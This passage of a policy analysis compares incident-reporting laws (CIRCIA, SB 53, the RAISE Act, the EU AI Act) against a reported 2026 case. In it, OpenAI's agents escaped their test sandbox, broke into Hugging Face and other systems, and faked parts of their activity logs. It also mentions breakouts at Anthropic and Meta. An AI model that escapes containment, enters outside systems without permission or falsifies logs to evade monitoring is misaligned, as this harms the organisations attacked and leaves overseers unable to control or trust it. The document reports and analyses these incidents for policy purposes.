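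Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that its draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). A company that reports to another federal agency may not have to report again if CISA has a sharing agreement with that agency. The 2022 Act sets no fine for missing a deadline, but CISA can subpoena the information and go to court if the company ignores the subpoena.

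In some ways these required reports have more protection than voluntary reports do under the 2015 Act. Both laws exempt reports from FOIA and preserve legal privilege, but the 2022 Act also keeps the report itself out of evidence, which the 2015 Act does not expressly do. Customers who sue a bank after a theft could not use its report to show what the bank had known, though they could still demand its logs and emails.

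The 2022 Act also bars regulators from acting against a company on information they got solely from its report, unless they accept reports made to CISA in place of reports to themselves. Unlike the similar limit in the 2015 Act, this one is not restricted to "lawful" activity. If a company waits for a subpoena instead of reporting, CISA may pass its answers to prosecutors and regulators.

CISA must use the reports to warn others, without naming the victim. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) describes the aim as spotting trends across industries and alerting defenders in time for them to protect themselves.

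None of this is in operation yet. CISA published its draft rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025, then its own targets of May and September 2026. Companies had objected that the draft covered too many of them, duplicated other reporting rules and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). More than 1,200 people joined further meetings in June. Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) suggests that these meetings offered clues to how CISA might resolve the main disputes. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*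 (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

The rule may cover large AI developers as information technology companies, but the duty to report falls on the company whose systems an attacker has compromised. If the rule had been in force in July 2026 and had covered Hugging Face, Hugging Face would probably have had to report the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did there, although it might have had to report that they had taken over one of its own servers.

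### What counts as an AI incident

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. New York's governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

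The two texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. It is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or escape from human control
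- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

These thresholds are very high. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the theft alone would not require the developer to notify either state. The 2015 Act would probably protect the developer if it chose to warn its competitors.

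The deception category is the closest either law comes to requiring a report on model behaviour, and the attack on Hugging Face tested it. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text of the law excludes only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack.

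Sixteen days after the hearing, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The state could still argue that an attack that hurt nobody did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported, since it has the logs and the state usually doesn't.

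The EU AI Act of 2024 defines incidents more broadly. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is in this group. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

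The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can sign to help show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code also calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. The attack on Hugging Face fits these criteria much better than it fits those in SB 53, because the code doesn't require that anyone be injured. But the EU's duties apply to models on the European market, so it is less clear what a developer must report about an unreleased model.

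### How the laws compare

| | 2022 Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents; the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
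| Recipient | CISA | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from FOIA; limits on use by regulators and in court | Exempt from the state's public records law | Exempt from the state's public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
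| Penalty | Subpoena and court enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whether other companies learn of it | Yes, through CISA warnings that leave out the victim's name | Only through an annual summary without names, from 2027 | Only through an annual summary without names, from 2028 | No duty to tell other developers |
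| Reports so far | None, because the rule is not in force | No public count | None, because the law is not in force | No public count found |

California's reporting website, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts incident reports from developers and the public but does not show how many it has received. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own that summer, but these did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The lack of known reports may mean that developers are ignoring the law or that no incident has met its definition.

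The state penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. A smaller developer with a sufficiently powerful model must also report, but faces no fine under either law for failing to. The fines are small for the biggest companies. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about what OpenAI spent every two days in October to review its agents' past activity. The EU's fines could be much larger, but the Commission could not impose them on these developers until August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

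Both states exempt reports from public records requests, but their laws do not stop regulators from acting on a report or plaintiffs from using one in court. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers under the same law. If a developer's model attacks an organisation, neither state requires the developer to tell that organisation.

### The case for a duty

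Voluntary disclosure in 2026 left a lot out. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had no such incidents. Meta's disclosure soon supported that warning. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed attack in May, in which agents had taken over a German website. The case shows that the public and other developers can wait months for information if its release depends on the company. It does not show that OpenAI was hiding anything, because the company may not have known about the attack for part of that time.

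A legal duty also reduces the disadvantage of being the first to admit a problem. If every developer must report an agent that breaks into an outside system, a report is less likely to make one company look more careless than the rest. Executives would also have less to argue about when deciding whether to report. OpenAI told the Australian parliament that it had been trying to work out its own standard for when to notify people, and a statute could have set one.

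Employees who disclose violations make it harder for a company to ignore its duty to report incidents. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for handling the risk of such incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law. New York's law has no similar provision.

Large developers must also send both states summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries could alert officials, before any harm occurs, to a model that tends to evade monitoring, but the developer writes the assessment and chooses what to put in the summary.

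But a duty does this only for the incidents it covers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI, which opposed that earlier bill, called in August 2026 for a stronger SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The part of the proposal that Engadget quotes is about monitoring, and the state would still have to decide which of the findings a developer must report.

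A simple rule would require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. The usual objection to such a broad definition, that it produces too many minor reports, is serious for a CISA rule covering 316,000 organisations but less so for AI, because few companies train very large models. California's attorney general counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), and a small office could read that many reports.

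### The case for voluntary sharing

Companies write a required report partly to protect themselves. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies preparing for the 2022 Act to involve lawyers when they assess an incident, so that the assessment is part of a "privileged internal investigation". The advice is sensible for the company, but it encourages reports that contain little beyond what the law requires. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. A developer could provide all of that without including anything that other developers could search for in their own logs.

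Anthropic's voluntary account of its three breaches was much more useful, because it covered the models' reasoning, which neither state's form includes. Voluntary reports can also be quicker. OpenAI reported the flaw in JFrog's software within a day of finding the compromised server, whereas SB 53 would allow 15 days even for an incident it covers.

However, a company that shares voluntarily can describe an incident as a technical flaw, as OpenAI's first email about the Medicare portal did, and omit its own model's role, which is usually embarrassing. It also controls what outsiders may examine. OpenAI's outside investigators agreed not to assess how well its safeguards worked or how effectively it responded.

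On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". The lawsuit came less than three months after OpenAI published its technical report. Lawyers at other developers may now advise against publishing such reports, even if the attorney general would have sued without OpenAI's.

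The same lawsuit also supports the argument for requiring reports, because it suggests that a company may be open about one incident and much less so about the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and said in November that the company still had not answered detailed questions about its incidents.

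The best reasons to keep a voluntary channel between developers are its speed and the detail of its reports, but these are weak grounds for relying on it alone, because developers are often least willing to send the reports that others most need.

### Protecting a required report and passing it on

The 2022 Act shows how a law can require a report and also protect it. Suppose a developer finds on Monday that an agent left its test network through a connection that should have been closed and copied files from another company. A similar law for AI could work like this:

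1. The developer tells the other company at once, and by Thursday sends a short notice to a single federal office.
2. The notice is exempt from FOIA, and nobody can use it as evidence against the developer or as the sole basis for regulatory action. The developer's logs and emails remain available to courts and investigators.
3. The office removes the names of the developer, the model and the victim, and by the next day warns other developers to check their test networks for the same kind of connection.
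4. The developer sends a fuller account later. The EU's code already works in stages, with updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that.

Even a brief warning could help, as when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own. The office could also accept voluntary reports of near misses, such as an agent that found an open connection but did not use it, and give them the same protections. The 2022 Act already protects voluntary reports to CISA this way.

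Congress would probably have to pass such a law, since a state cannot stop a federal regulator from using a report or reliably control what courts elsewhere do with it. Both state laws anticipate a federal system by letting their agencies accept reports made under a federal law that is at least as strict instead of separate state reports, though New York would still want a copy. New York's office can also write rules on "sharing plans and protocols", which might let it require developers to share some lessons with each other before Congress acts.

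Competitors would soon work out which developer an anonymous warning came from. CISA can usually hide one victim among thousands of companies, but only a handful of developers train the most advanced models, and a warning about an agent that attacked a large AI platform might fit only one recent event. Removing more detail would hide the developer better but could make the warning as hard to use as many AIS indicators. It may be more realistic to assume that competitors will guess the source and to protect the developer from the legal consequences.

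The protection could also be too broad. If it covered the facts as well as the report, a developer could file a notice after every failure to keep its evidence from victims. The 2022 Act avoids this by protecting only the report and documents created solely to prepare it. Parties may still dispute which documents those are, particularly if lawyers direct the investigation from the start.

The federal office would also hold reports on how advanced models escape their controls, some describing unfixed weaknesses, which would be valuable to an intruder who stole them. The office could reduce the damage by leaving technical details out of the first notice and sending them only to developers that need them.

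A new reporting duty might also make developers more cautious in their private exchanges, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned. For example, a rival's warning could lead a developer to search its logs and find an incident that it then has to report. The law could reduce this caution by protecting incidents found through such warnings, but having to admit them would still hurt the developer.

A similar problem arises even without sharing, because the deadline under all these laws starts when the company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. A developer that never searches its agents' logs may therefore never have anything to report. A 72-hour deadline would not have helped OpenAI and Anthropic discover their agents' intrusions any sooner. A reporting law would work better alongside a duty to monitor, such as the one OpenAI proposed for California. For small developers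 to afford it, that duty would have to focus on the riskiest tests, such as those in which a developer has turned off a model's safeguards and told it to hack.
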